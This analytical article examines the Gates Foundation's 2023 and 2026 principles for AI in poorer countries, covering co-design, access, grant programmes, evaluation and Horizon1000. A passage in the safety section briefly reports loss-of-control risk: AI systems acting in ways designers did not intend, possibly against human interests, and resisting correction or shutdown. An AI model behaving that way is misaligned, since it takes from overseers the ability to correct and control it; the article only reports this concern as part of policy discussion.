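# The Gates Foundation's principles for responsible and equitable AI

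## What the foundation published in 2023 and in 2026

The Gates Foundation has twice published principles for its work with artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 its chief executive, Mark Suzman, set out six headings under which the foundation would use AI and fund others to use it, in *The first principles guiding our work with AI* (the 2023 principles). On 23 October 2026 the foundation published a new statement, *Principles guiding our work with AI* (the 2026 principles), also under Suzman's name. Both deal mainly with people in poorer countries.

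Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the foundation in 2000, and it was still called the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation in 2023. The foundation's *Foundation Fact Sheet* lists 2,215 employees at the end of 2025 and an unaudited endowment of $92 billion in June 2026. The foundation spent $8.47 billion in 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, global development, which covers polio and other immunisation, and global health together received a little under half of that. Programmes in the United States received $847 million. AI is not a separate programme area, so its funding comes from other budgets.

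Gates announced in May 2025 that the foundation would close on 31 December 2045, according to the foundation's page about its trust. Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years* (2025) quotes him as expecting it to spend more than $200 billion by then. Suzman plans to spend $9 billion a year for the next five years, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). Newsday reported in February 2026 that at least 70% of funding over the two decades will go towards ending preventable deaths of mothers and children and controlling infectious diseases. The foundation also aims to reduce poverty through its work on American education and on farming in poorer countries.

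Suzman joined the foundation in 2007 and has run it since 2020, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson's *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* (2026). He works under the direction of Gates and a governing board, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). Gates is also trustee of the separate trust that holds the endowment. Apart from him, the foundation's board and staff have no influence over the trust's investments and know only what it must disclose publicly.

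The foundation's writing on AI repeatedly uses the abbreviations LLM and LMICs. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the best-known product of this kind, that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write in ordinary language. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income group, from the very poorest to the fairly prosperous. Suzman uses the income terms loosely. In his passage on partnership in programme design, he writes of "low-income countries", the World Bank's definition of which would exclude India and Kenya, both lower-middle-income countries in 2023. He presumably means LMICs in general.

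### How the 2023 principles came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following spring, the foundation had already funded dozens of projects that applied machine learning to health and development, but Suzman writes that LLMs had become widely available and had fundamentally altered what might be possible. In March 2023, the foundation set up an internal Global AI Task Force to coordinate its thinking and define what role AI should play in its work. About two months later, it published the principles and announced that it was forming an advisory committee of outside experts on ethics and equity.

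The foundation probably published the principles around 21 May 2023. The photograph that accompanied them, of a young farmer looking at a tablet, is still on the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* page. Its file is in a folder for May 2023, and the file name includes the date 05212023. That was a Sunday, so the text may well have gone up a day or more later. Devex's *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use*, an article from about June 2023, quotes the text and calls it an "initial set" of guiding principles, so it was public by then. The foundation had by then also closed its first call for small AI grants, after receiving more than 1,300 proposals.

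Suzman's six headings, with the main point under each, are these:

- Adhere to our core values: use AI to promote equity and opportunity for poor communities, and manage its downsides.
- Promote co-design and inclusivity: treat low-income countries as partners in designing programmes, and not merely as end-users.
- Proceed responsibly: follow existing laws, industry standards and ethical guidelines, and start with a few uses of AI before expanding.
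- Address privacy and security: assess both regularly, and have safeguards ready before anyone collects sensitive data.
- Build for equitable access: attend to who owns, maintains and supports AI tools as well as who receives them.
- Ensure transparency: keep grants on the public record and share data as widely as possible as a public good.

Safety and accountability come up only in passing and have no headings of their own. Suzman uses the word "safe" once, when he describes the task force's job as mapping a path that is "safe, ethical, and equitable". Accountability appears as one of the advisory committee's purposes and again, next to transparency, in a list of measures under privacy. He discusses much of what other organisations would file under AI safety, such as caution about errors and gradual expansion, under responsible conduct or in the introduction.

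The headings fit the foundation's interests. The foundation mostly funds uses of AI in clinics, schools and farming, and in 2023 it worried mainly that the technology would fail the people the foundation serves or not reach them. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, similarly describes the foundation as focused less on funding safeguards than on spreading the technology's benefits.

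### The argument for taking part

Suzman begins by arguing that earlier technologies brought uneven benefits, for various reasons but mainly because people in poor settings lack access to innovations. He gives no figures for this in the principles. In a speech a few weeks later, *London Tech Week 2023*, Suzman (2023) said, as an example, that wealthy countries take ultrasound and x-rays for granted while two-thirds of the world has no access to them.

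He then writes that LLMs find patterns in large data sets, and that marginalised communities have had no "seat at the table" in shaping the models. A model may therefore represent those communities less accurately than regions with better data. He infers that errors and inherited biases are significantly more likely where such data are used, and adds that false information is particularly damaging in health and development, where people act on it. He concludes that AI will deliver its potential gains only if the people it is meant to benefit take part in developing it.

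The steps are not equally well supported. Suzman first says that the models "may be" less accurate for poorly represented groups, then that errors are "significantly more likely". Both claims are plausible, but how much worse a given model performs in a given language or clinic has to be measured case by case, and it will change as models improve.

A larger gap is that the premise about data does not by itself support the conclusion about participation. A company in California could pay for recordings of Hausa or Telugu speech, train on them and cut its error rate without giving any Hausa or Telugu speaker influence over what it builds. If poor data were the only problem, buying better data would be enough. The case for co-design requires a further claim, either that outsiders will not know which data and tools a place needs, or that people have a right to a say in systems that affect them.

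Suzman makes both kinds of argument. In the principles he argues mostly on practical grounds, saying that sharing concerns and information across countries will make AI fit for purpose and sensitive to context. In the London speech he comes closer to claiming a right, saying that communities "must have a say" in how others build and introduce AI that affects their lives. A tool that outsiders designed and that works well in trials would meet the practical standard, but someone who believes communities have a right to a say could still object to it.

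The word "only" is also too strong. In the same speech, Suzman credits COVID-19 vaccines with saving 20 million lives in 2021, and few people would attribute most of that success to co-design with the recipients. The case for early participation is stronger for LLMs, though. A vaccine works in much the same way wherever a nurse gives it, but the quality of a model's answer depends on the language of the question and on local facts such as which drugs the clinic stocks.

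### What standing the 2023 text has

The 2023 principles are a statement of intent. Suzman calls them the foundation's "initial approach" and promises that it will refine and adapt them as it works with partners, gains experience and sees how AI develops. He gives no date or procedure for a review.

Suzman commits the foundation more firmly under some headings than others. He is firmest about its own conduct, saying it "will" invest in evidence for the responsible use of AI, draw on existing law and standards, and expand in steps. Under transparency, he reports two existing practices, a public record of grants and a conflict-of-interest policy. He is less firm on privacy. He says regular assessments will be "important" and safeguards before data collection "vital", but not whether the foundation or the organisations it funds must carry them out. Devex's article reported the principle as saying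 that the foundation regularly conducts such assessments, which is a stronger promise than Suzman made. He defines equitable access but does not promise any action on it.

The text places no specific duty on grantees. Suzman describes no test that a project must pass before it is funded or expanded, and no penalty for ignoring the principles. The closest he comes is the advisory committee, which was to provide accountability among grantees as well as inside the foundation. Funders usually bind grantees through grant agreements, which he does not mention. A patient harmed by a tool that the foundation had funded would have to rely on national law or a contract, because the principles alone would give little basis for a claim.

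The 2023 principles don't set detailed rules, which is common for a document of this kind. There was some sense in this, because the foundation had set up its task force two months earlier and ChatGPT had been out for half a year, so detailed rules might have dated quickly. The foundation does impose hard conditions elsewhere. Fortune reported in February 2026 that it requires the corporations it works with to offer what they develop to poorer countries without any markup. An outsider who knew a company's costs and prices could tell whether it had complied. The 2023 principles contain nothing comparable, although such a rule would fit well under equitable access.

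### The 2026 principles

The 2023 text remained the foundation's public reference for about three years. The foundation's *Making AI work for more people* still pointed readers to it in May 2026, but the *AI for Equity* page on the foundation's site now lists the October 2026 statement in its place. The 2023 wording is therefore evidence of what the foundation promised then, not a guide to its present policy.

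In 2023 Suzman was introducing a technology that the foundation was beginning to explore. In September 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI work, a month after Gates wrote that all of its work would "take full advantage of AI", as Pollard reported. The second statement, dated 23 October both on the statement itself and in the Gates Foundation's *Artificial intelligence Archives*, no longer has the word "first" in its title. By then AI was part of the foundation's plans in health, education and agriculture.

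Suzman opens the new statement with a diagnosis of the problem and lessons from the foundation's 25 years. He keeps the moral starting point of the 2023 text but describes the problem differently.

| Point | 2023 principles | Opening of the 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Everyone should be able to live a healthy life and reach their full potential | Everyone should have the opportunity to reach their full potential |
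| Source of the inequality | Training data, and who has a voice in building the models | Training data, the infrastructure that runs AI and the markets that fund it |
| State of affairs | An open question: AI may serve lower-income countries or widen existing gaps | A present fact: the benefits go largely to people who have always been first in line |
| Governments | Share the work with companies, charities and civil society | Define their own priorities, with support |
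| Private companies | Needed for progress, but their commercial interest is a reason for transparency | Can widen access to innovation under the right conditions |
| Measuring progress | Lives saved and opportunities provided | Data systems that show who benefits and who does not |

The change in the second row matters most. In 2023 Suzman was referring to limited digital infrastructure within LMICs, which would make AI harder to use there. In 2026 he writes about who holds the means of producing AI, and he places its data, infrastructure and funding markets in a handful of wealthy countries. Co-design can improve a particular tool but doesn't move data centres or investors, so a foundation that accepts the new diagnosis has reason to pay for more than better consultation. Suzman's list of lessons suggests the same, since it includes strengthening local capacity so that progress lasts.

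In these opening paragraphs he argues from the distribution of power and money and does not repeat the 2023 argument about error rates and bias. This omission does not show that the foundation has abandoned its concern with errors or any of the six earlier commitments, because an introduction explains why an organisation wants principles without settling what they require.

A month earlier, the foundation had been more concrete about remedies, but in a summary of its annual report on global development rather than in a set of principles for itself. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) says AI could benefit everyone if the tools work in every language people speak and are grounded in local data and realities, and if countries and communities have enough expertise and access to shape the tools themselves. It also argues that decisions over the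 next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits.

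## Co-design and equitable access

In the 2023 principles, co-design covers who shapes an AI tool, and equitable access covers who can get, own and maintain it. On co-design, Suzman writes that low-income countries must be "essential collaborators and partners in program design and uses", by which he means sharing insights, concerns and information across organisations and places.

Helping to design a tool is different from owning it. Suppose a company builds a phone adviser for midwives in Malawi, who can ask it in Chichewa what to do when a woman bleeds heavily after giving birth. The company might consult midwives by showing them a prototype, then decide for itself what to change. Midwives and the health ministry might instead set the design, choosing which emergencies the adviser covers, whether it works without a signal and when it must tell a midwife to call a doctor. Or the ministry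 might own the data and the system, which would let it keep the midwives' recorded questions and replace the underlying model with a competitor's. Even if midwives designed every screen, they could lose the adviser when a grant ran out, and the ministry could own a tool that no midwife had wanted.

Suzman clearly asks for consultation. "Partners in program design" suggests more, but the only activity he names is sharing information, which a company can do while keeping every decision to itself. He also refers to countries rather than users, so the foundation could satisfy the wording by working with a ministry that had never consulted users such as midwives. He includes ownership in equitable access without saying who should own what. Under transparency, he wants data shared as widely as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a community's right to refuse. The 2023 principles therefore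 require consultation and suggest shared design, but they give nobody in an LMIC a claim to own the data or the running system.

### The 2023 Grand Challenges call

The foundation first had a chance to practise co-design in spring 2023, when it invited proposals for small projects using LLMs through Grand Challenges, its programme of open calls for research on set problems. In the text of the call, *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, the foundation went further than Suzman did in the principles. It wanted tools for LMICs to be "locally driven and owned", and communities to decide for themselves how safe a tool must be and whether AI was of any use to them.

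The foundation wanted investigators in LMICs to lead, and it refused to consider proposals that left most of the work to teams outside those countries or did not engage local or regional decision-makers. It gave priority to projects that would spend at least 80% of the money at LMIC institutions.

But the foundation also refused any proposal that did not use ChatGPT-4 or something equally capable, which in spring 2023 meant in practice a model from an American company. Applicants could choose the problem, the users and the language, but had little choice of model. They had only three months and up to $100,000. That is enough to build and try out a prototype, but three months is too short to learn whether a clinic can afford to keep it.

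Applications closed on 5 June, according to fundsforNGOs. The 1,300-odd proposals arrived within two weeks, and more than 80% came from LMICs, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Gates Foundation picks Nigerian, 49 other global health, devt projects*. GeekWire reported that the foundation raised the budget from $3 million to $5 million. In August, the foundation announced 48 recipients, or fewer than four per hundred proposals.

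The table counts the recipients listed in Grand Challenges' *All Awards* and sorts them by the World Bank's income groups in mid-2023. It leaves out a grant made that summer to an institute in Shenzhen because China is not among the 17 countries the Gates Foundation (2023) announced.

| Income group | Countries and number of grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | South Africa 7, Brazil 6 | 13 |
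| Lower-middle | India 5, Kenya 5, Nigeria 4, Ghana 3, Tanzania 3, Bangladesh 2, Pakistan 2, Vietnam 2, Lebanon 1, Nepal 1, Senegal 1 | 29 |
| Low | Uganda 3, Malawi 1, Mali 1, Rwanda 1 | 6 |

Only six of the 48 grants went to "low-income countries" in the strict sense of Suzman's phrase, though Africa as a whole received 29. Judging by their names, 11 recipients are universities, about 19 are companies, and about 18 are non-profits, hospitals or research institutes. None is a government ministry, although the principle describes countries as the partners. Lack, who reviewed the awards for ICTworks, classed 36 of the projects as health and four as education.

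A recipient's address can also give a wrong impression of how local a project is. The South African arm of Dimagi, an American software company, planned to design a coaching chatbot with 10 to 20 community health volunteers in Malawi. The Kenyan office of Dalberg, an international consultancy, planned a WhatsApp chatbot for health officials that would start in Guinea. Both projects gave local people a part in the design, but each grant holder was in another country.

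The word "co-design" appears in only two of the 48 summaries, Dimagi's and the one for Your Choice, a chatbot from the Wits Health Consortium in Johannesburg. The chatbot asks people about their sexual history to assess their risk of HIV. People often withhold this information from nurses for fear of stigma. The consortium planned to design the app with people at risk and then evaluate a prototype with 550 public health workers and clients.

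Around nine other teams planned some role for users in the design without using the word "co-design". IntelliSOFT, a Kenyan company building an app about diet, exercise and alcohol, went furthest, with an advisory board of officials, researchers and young people to guide the design and analysis. Many of the remaining teams planned to involve users only as testers. The summaries describe what applicants intended to do, so they are weak evidence of how much influence users eventually had.

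The Rwandan project shows why a local team might accept a foreign model. The Center for AI Policy and Innovation in Kigali wanted a tool on malnutrition for community health workers who speak Kinyarwanda. Training a Kinyarwanda model from scratch would have cost too much, so the team planned to use GPT-4 for the knowledge and an existing English–Kinyarwanda translation model for the conversation. The plan was sensible, but GPT-4 would supply the medical content of the answers, and the team could not inspect that model.

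At least one recipient's work evidently outlasted the three-month grant. Maryam Mustafa, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, proposed a voice assistant called Awaaz-e-Sehat, which would turn a health worker's spoken answers into a medical record in Urdu. Mustafa planned to test it by collecting records from 500 patients at Shalamar Hospital. Three years later, in May 2026, the Gates Foundation described Mustafa as building an AI tool for maternal care in Pakistan. That description doesn't show how well the assistant performed.

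The foundation followed its first round of grants with another. Grand Challenges (2024) announced more than fifty further grants in July 2024, this time through a network of partner programmes. According to the call for that round, the partners included programmes in Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Senegal and South Africa, as well as a pan-African one. If those programmes chose the grantees, the choice was made closer to the places concerned than it could be under a single call from Seattle.

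### Later spending on access

A midwife cannot use an AI adviser that does not work in her language, so language data is an obvious place to start widening access. More than 90% of the data used to train early LLMs came from English-language sources, according to the foundation's announcement, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (allAfrica, 2026). The foundation and other donors in the AI for Development Funders Collaborative have jointly pledged $10 million to bring African languages into AI models. Split evenly among Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, that would be about $5,000 each, so the donors will have to favour some over others.

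The foundation is also putting $7.5 million into an "AI scaling hub" in Rwanda for health, agriculture and education. This is closer to the maintenance and support in Suzman's definition. A team that has a working prototype but has run out of money needs someone to connect the prototype to clinics, train the staff and fix the software. A hub could do that for many tools at once. The hub would increase Rwanda's ownership only if Rwandan institutions ran it and held the data.

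These sums are small compared with the $1 billion the foundation pledged in September 2026, an amount Suzman expects to grow (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Spread over two years, the pledge equals about one-eighteenth of the foundation's planned annual spending. About $400 million will go to education, $400 million to health, $100 million to agriculture, and $100 million to language data and other digital groundwork.

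Not all of this funding provides access in the sense of the 2023 principles. Part of the education money will pay for tools in American classrooms, and part of the health money will pay for drug and vaccine discovery. Both may be good uses, but neither gives a clinic in a poor country an AI tool that it can own and maintain. The language money fits the principle best. It is about ten times the earlier African pledge, although it also covers other regions and work beyond languages.

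With the pledge, the foundation took a firmer position on data than Suzman had in 2023. According to allAfrica, it called for countries and communities to decide how data is "managed and protected", which is close to owning it. It also called for affordable access to the technology, which it said would need action from technology companies and money from governments. But the foundation was describing what the world should do, and it did not present either demand as a condition of its own grants.

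A week later the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners to improve AI in underrepresented languages. The partners include Google, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, with which the Gates Foundation already had a $200 million partnership. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the coalition hopes to reach more than 3 billion people in five years, mostly by coordinating work already under way. Suzman said the foundation would want to build these language sets even if AI development stopped tomorrow. He has a good case, since existing models would be more useful to Wolof or Luganda speakers if they handled those languages better.

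However, the same data will also help the big laboratories. If the partners published a large set of Wolof recordings, a start-up in Dakar could use it, but so could Google, which has far more computing power and an app already on people's phones. Wolof speakers would probably get better tools either way, but it is much less certain that anyone in Senegal would own one of those tools.

### Price and licence terms

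Suzman discussed the foundation's terms for working with companies in an Associated Press report carried by The Republic in February 2026. The foundation's no-markup rule is the firmest commitment on access it has described. Suzman also said that "wherever possible" the foundation looks for open-source, interoperable tools so that users aren't locked into one company. The subject came up in connection with Horizon1000, the foundation's partnership with OpenAI for clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

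A no-markup rule suits vaccines better than chatbots. A child needs only a few doses of a vaccine, but a chatbot costs money each time a midwife asks it something, for as long as the clinic uses it. Even a supplier that charges only its costs could charge more than a district health budget can bear. The rule also applies to what companies develop when they work with the foundation, so a company that builds a clinic tool on a general model it already sells could offer the tool at cost and still earn its usual profit on the model.

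Open source has a similar gap, because a ministry might receive all of an application's code and find that it sends every question to a closed model in another country. Interoperability matters more here because it would let the ministry switch the application to a different model. But "wherever possible" is a weak promise, and outsiders cannot tell how often the foundation has found it possible unless it publishes the terms of its agreements.

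### The dependence objection

Several researchers worry that LMICs will be left adapting models that others design and price. In *Equitable intelligence for Africa*, Bain and Njei (2025) warn that African countries could become locked into technological dependence. They argue that a country using AI it neither built nor understands loses the ability to detect bias, contest decisions and protect patients' rights. They want African researchers to train models on African data, and they propose an index that would score AI in global health on measures including who owns the data and who shares in the benefits.

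de Almeida, Rumi and colleagues (2026), in *The AI4GH community of practice*, similarly warn that LMICs may end up supplying data while others make the decisions, which some scholars call data colonialism. Both papers are about AI in global health generally, and neither is a criticism of the Gates Foundation. Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure (2023), in *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative*, do take the foundation itself as their subject.

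Canadian and British public bodies fund the programme that de Almeida and colleagues describe, so the objection isn't to foreign money as such. The programme's partners sit on a steering committee that oversees the network's work, and regional institutions pass money on to research teams. One of these institutions, the Infectious Diseases Institute in Kampala, also won one of the foundation's 48 grants in 2023, so the same people may have worked under both arrangements.

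The objection is partly right about the foundation's own record. Researchers in LMICs led the 2023 projects and chose the problems within the call's themes. But ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 30 of the 48 summaries. If OpenAI raised its prices or retired a version, a clinic in Kano would have to accept the change or rebuild its tool, even if it had consulted its health workers carefully.

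The foundation accepts much of this criticism. Juliana Rotich, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur on its advisory committee, said in 2023 that most AI tools come from the Global North and rely on poor data about everyone else, according to Condia's *Africans secured 60% of the Gates Foundation’s $5M fund*. A foundation official told Exemplars in Global Health that its role is to give scientists in low- and middle-income countries the opportunity to use AI, show what it can do and get help to expand. The official had given a model a typical case of HIV with tuberculosis, at first without a location, and judged that a first-year medical student would have failed for giving the same answer.

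That answer addresses local knowledge better than local control. The foundation can fairly reply that it can't afford to give countries local control of the most advanced models. Suzman told Pollard that the pledged sums are a "tiny proportion" of what technology giants spend on their commercial products. Few rich countries could train such a model either. Bain and Njei's remedy seems out of reach if it means building rivals to those models, but it is much more practical if it means training smaller models on local data and having the expertise to audit the large ones. John Halamka, president of the Mayo Clinic Platform, takes a similar view. He has worked with the foundation before but has no part in the Rwandan project, and he told the Associated Press that such projects need to empower local authorities to develop and fine-tune the model for their own population.

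A ministry's dependence on a foreign model is tolerable if the ministry can stop using it. To do that, the ministry would need to hold its own data, be able to switch to another model, and have the staff and money to keep the service running during the switch. The foundation could make the first two a condition of its grants, as it already does with markups, and the Rwandan hub could help with the third.

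## Safety, evidence and gradual scaling

Even if a ministry is free to drop a bad tool, it needs evidence that the tool is bad. Suzman addresses this under "Proceed responsibly" in the 2023 principles. He promises that the foundation will rely on established law, industry standards and ethical guidelines, and that it will begin with a "confined set of use cases" and expand gradually as evidence accumulates.

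### What the two promises require

The value of the first promise depends on a country's existing rules. Suzman names no law, standard or guideline. If a regulator licenses diagnostic software, a developer may have to show how accurate its tool is before a clinic can use it. Otherwise, the developer has only industry standards and ethical guidelines to follow, and Suzman doesn't say which ones apply or who decides if they conflict.

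The second promise covers both the number of uses and the number of people each use reaches, which can grow separately. The 2023 grants already covered many uses, with 48 teams trying LLMs on problems from HIV risk to malnutrition, but each use reached few people. That was a reasonable way to begin, because nobody knew in 2023 which uses would turn out well, and a failed prototype that reaches only a few hundred people does limited damage.

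By 2026 the foundation was no longer confining its uses of AI in any ordinary sense. According to Devex, Gates said in January that the foundation had "three big scenarios" for AI, which were virtual tutors, virtual doctors and virtual agricultural advisers. In August he extended the ambition to all of the foundation's work. The promise now mainly limits how fast each tool spreads.

Even that limit is loose, because Suzman's statement that the foundation will scale up "as the evidence base is built out" can be read two ways. If the phone adviser for Malawian midwives started in 20 clinics, the statement could mean that the foundation would wait for results from those clinics before paying for 200 more, or that it could pay for the 200 straight away and gather evidence as it went. Suzman doesn't say which he means, or what result would make the foundation stop.

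The strict reading matters more for some tools than for others. Pollard mentions that the foundation plans a tool to check clinicians' reports for symptoms they have overlooked. The clinician has already examined the patient, so the tool will usually fail by missing something the clinician also missed or by wasting time on a false alarm. The principles don't distinguish between this tool and one that tells a mother directly whether her child needs a hospital, where nobody would catch a mistake before it affected the child.

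### Two meanings of safety

In 2023, Suzman described the dangers of AI as wrong answers, bias against poorly represented groups, misinformation and misuse of information. He added that AI may pose "unique risks" in places with few resources. A typical case is a nurse who gives the wrong dose because she followed a chatbot's answer. Local testing and human oversight can reduce this kind of harm.

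Researchers who study the most advanced AI often use "safety" to refer to a different risk, that a very capable system could pursue aims its makers never intended and that people could then fail to correct it or shut it down. Testing a triage tool in a rural clinic does little to assess this risk, which depends mostly on how a few companies train and guard their strongest models. Suzman does not raise it in the 2023 principles.

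In an essay of August 2026, Gates describes three large risks: that many jobs will disappear for good, that AI will help people do more harm, and that it will stunt children's development and displace human relationships (Gates, 2026, *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the essay's Italian translation). Under the second risk, he discusses cyberattacks, engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and loss of control. In *Guest essay*, an abridged English version, he writes that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". He adds in the fuller text that stronger models might begin to act against human interests.

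He was blunter in interviews. He said in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) that there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. He told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was a problem for many years from now, but is no longer convinced. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he doesn't expect to see one. He therefore wants new national bodies to coordinate policy, and an international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties on the ozone layer.

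The $1 billion pledge came three weeks after the essay, and Pollard observed at the time that the foundation focuses less on funding safeguards than on spreading the technology's benefits. At the foundation's annual event the following week, Gates said that "we failed to build in the right human values", according to Pollard. The foundation also used the event to promote its language coalition with leading AI companies.

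Gates's call for new institutions is more consistent with the foundation's promotion of AI than it may seem. In the essay, he says he will personally press lawmakers and AI developers for these institutions, while the foundation will promote beneficial uses. He also told GeekWire that he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and that job losses will reach rich countries first. Suzman similarly told Pollard that governments must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and on children, and that the language work should go "full speed ahead" in the meantime. A Rwandan clinic that uses an existing model adds very little to the risk of anyone losing control of AI, so a health charity can reasonably fund the clinic.

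The division of labour works less well for drug and vaccine research. Gates told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free ones, because the same ability could help someone engineer a disease. The foundation will spend some of its health money on discovering drugs and vaccines, and Anthropic is helping it speed up vaccine development. If scientists on those projects use such models, the foundation could make monitoring a condition of their grants without waiting for a law.

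### The editorial in *BMJ Global Health*

The main published criticism of the foundation's AI work concerns everyday safety. Shaffer and colleagues, who work on sociology and ethics at universities in Vermont, Oxford and Cape Town, made it in a November 2023 editorial for *BMJ Global Health*. They criticize that August's announcement of the 48 grants, not Suzman's principles.

Critics have long accused the foundation of favouring "magic bullet" technical solutions to problems with historical and political roots, and Shaffer and colleagues see the grants as another example. They accept that new tools and medicines have often improved lives, but only for people with access to them and control over their use. They conclude that the "unfettered imposition" of LLMs on health systems that are already fragile and fragmented "risks doing far more harm than good".

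The criticism of magic bullets is fair about causes, but it doesn't fully support the critics' conclusion. Vaccines save children without addressing why a country is poor, and an AI tool might likewise help a patient without addressing the causes of a nursing shortage. The main danger is that the tool changes what governments do about those causes. A finance minister who believes that a chatbot can fill the gap may put off hiring nurses, and none of the foundation's six headings covers that risk.

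The fragility of health systems is a better reason for worry. In a large hospital, a pharmacist or senior doctor may notice a wrong dose before the patient takes it, but in a clinic with one nurse and a long queue, probably nobody will. The staff shortage that makes AI attractive also leaves the clinic without people to check it. But the nurse makes mistakes without AI too, and nobody checks those either. Whether the tool does more harm than good depends on whether she makes fewer mistakes with it, which has to be measured.

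"Unfettered imposition" is a poor description of the 2023 grants, which were small and short and went to teams based in LMICs that had chosen their own problems. Several teams planned to test their prototypes before anyone relied on them. The phrase would better fit a large programme with a target and a deadline. The foundation had no such programme in 2023, but it has one now.

### What the evidence shows so far

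Early tests supported Suzman's concern about bias. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) questioned four commercial models about medical misconceptions concerning race, drawing some questions from earlier research on trainee doctors' false beliefs. All four models repeated debunked claims. Those versions are long out of date, but *Same child, different risk*, a later paper on bias in how LLMs account for childhood obesity, describes growing evidence that leading models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic biases.

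The models in the 2023 test had presumably learned false ideas from their training data. Suzman worried about a slightly different problem, that some communities are missing from the data. More Kinyarwanda text would help with missing data but do little about false ideas, so a clinic tool needs separate tests for each.

*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, a paper critical of the enthusiasm for AI in global health, nonetheless cites encouraging results from a Kenyan study of almost 40,000 patient visits, in which an AI assistant cut clinicians' mistakes in diagnosis by 16% and in treatment by 13%. Because the study was large and took place in working clinics, its results are more relevant to a health ministry than a model's score on a medical exam. But the fall in errors doesn't show how many more patients recovered, because many wrong diagnoses do no lasting harm and a few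 are fatal.

The foundation's claims about farming are harder to assess. On its *AI for Equity* page, it reports "strong adoption" of AI advice and "meaningful boosts" to farmers' yields and incomes, but gives no figures and no comparison group. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the advice improved harvests, since good rain may have contributed more.

The page also links to an account of AI weather forecasts sent to 38 million farmers in India. Reaching so many people is easier to justify with a forecast than with a chatbot for patients, because anyone can check the forecast against the next week's weather. That check doesn't show whether the forecasts raise farmers' incomes. Researchers would have to compare farmers who received them with similar farmers who did not.

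### Evidence for AI in Health

Suzman promised in 2023 that the foundation would invest in evidence for the responsible use of AI. Its clearest step towards this came in February 2026, when the Gates Foundation, Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British health charity Wellcome announced the Evidence for AI in Health initiative (EVAH). They will spend $60 million on locally led evaluations of AI health tools in LMICs, funded under a $300 million research partnership that the three began in 2024. They did not publish how they will split the cost.

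They had a good argument for spending it. They cite a *Lancet* study that counted 86 randomised trials of AI tools in health worldwide from 2018 to 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. *Promise to Practice*, a review by a working group of global health universities, notes the World Health Organization's similar warning that too few people evaluate how well AI works in real settings.

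EVAH will pay for several kinds of study, including randomised trials. In such a trial, researchers might randomly choose 30 of 60 clinics to receive an AI tool, then compare how patients fare in the two groups. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the tool and not to better staff or richer patients. EVAH will also fund economic analyses of whether the tool is worth its cost and whether a health system could afford to run it everywhere, which matters a great deal for chatbots that charge by use. Other studies will cover how the tools fit into clinic routines and whether patients and staff trust them.

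The first call covers tools that help frontline workers decide on triage, diagnosis and referral in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia. The tools must be past early development. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), best known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and the African Population and Health Research Center coordinate applications and reviews and advise on study design. The funders said they would consult "country partners" to identify tools, giving priority to those trained on representative data and built for places with few resources. They did not say who makes the final choice or whether a health ministry can veto it. The announcement names no winning teams or tools because the call had only just opened.

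The funders also promised to make all findings freely available. That should include null results, in which clinics with the tool do no better than clinics without it. A ministry about to sign a contract needs those results as much as positive ones, and a company selling the tool has little reason to publish them. The promise is especially useful because the foundation already views AI favorably. In the same announcement, Trevor Mundel, its president of global health, said that "we are already seeing the positive impact" of AI in global health.

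EVAH has two limits as a basis for step-wise scaling. First, a trial can take years, and the developer may have replaced the model inside the tool by the time the results are published. The new model will often be better, but the trial won't have tested it, so researchers will need quick repeat tests after each change as well as one large trial. Second, the three funders did not tie their other spending to the results. Nothing in the announcement obliges the foundation to stop paying elsewhere for a tool that fails its evaluation.

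### Horizon1000

A month before EVAH, the foundation announced Horizon1000, a much more ambitious programme with OpenAI. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. According to GeekWire, the tools will help staff with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and give them medical information in local languages. The partners say the tools will follow national clinical guidelines.

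In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates (2026) writes that Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. At the present pace, closing that gap would take 180 years. He also cites an estimate that poor-quality care contributes to between 6 and 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. He says that AI tools will support health workers, not replace them.

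News reports have described the $50 million commitment differently. Pollard wrote that OpenAI "committed $50 million alongside the foundation" to train health workers in Rwandan clinics, which could mean that OpenAI is paying $50 million by itself. Fortune (2026) called it a joint commitment, and GeekWire reported "up to" $50 million from the two combined. The partners' own statements settle most of this, since Gates and *Horizon 1000* (OpenAI, 2026) both describe $50 million from the foundation and OpenAI together, in "funding, technology, and technical support".

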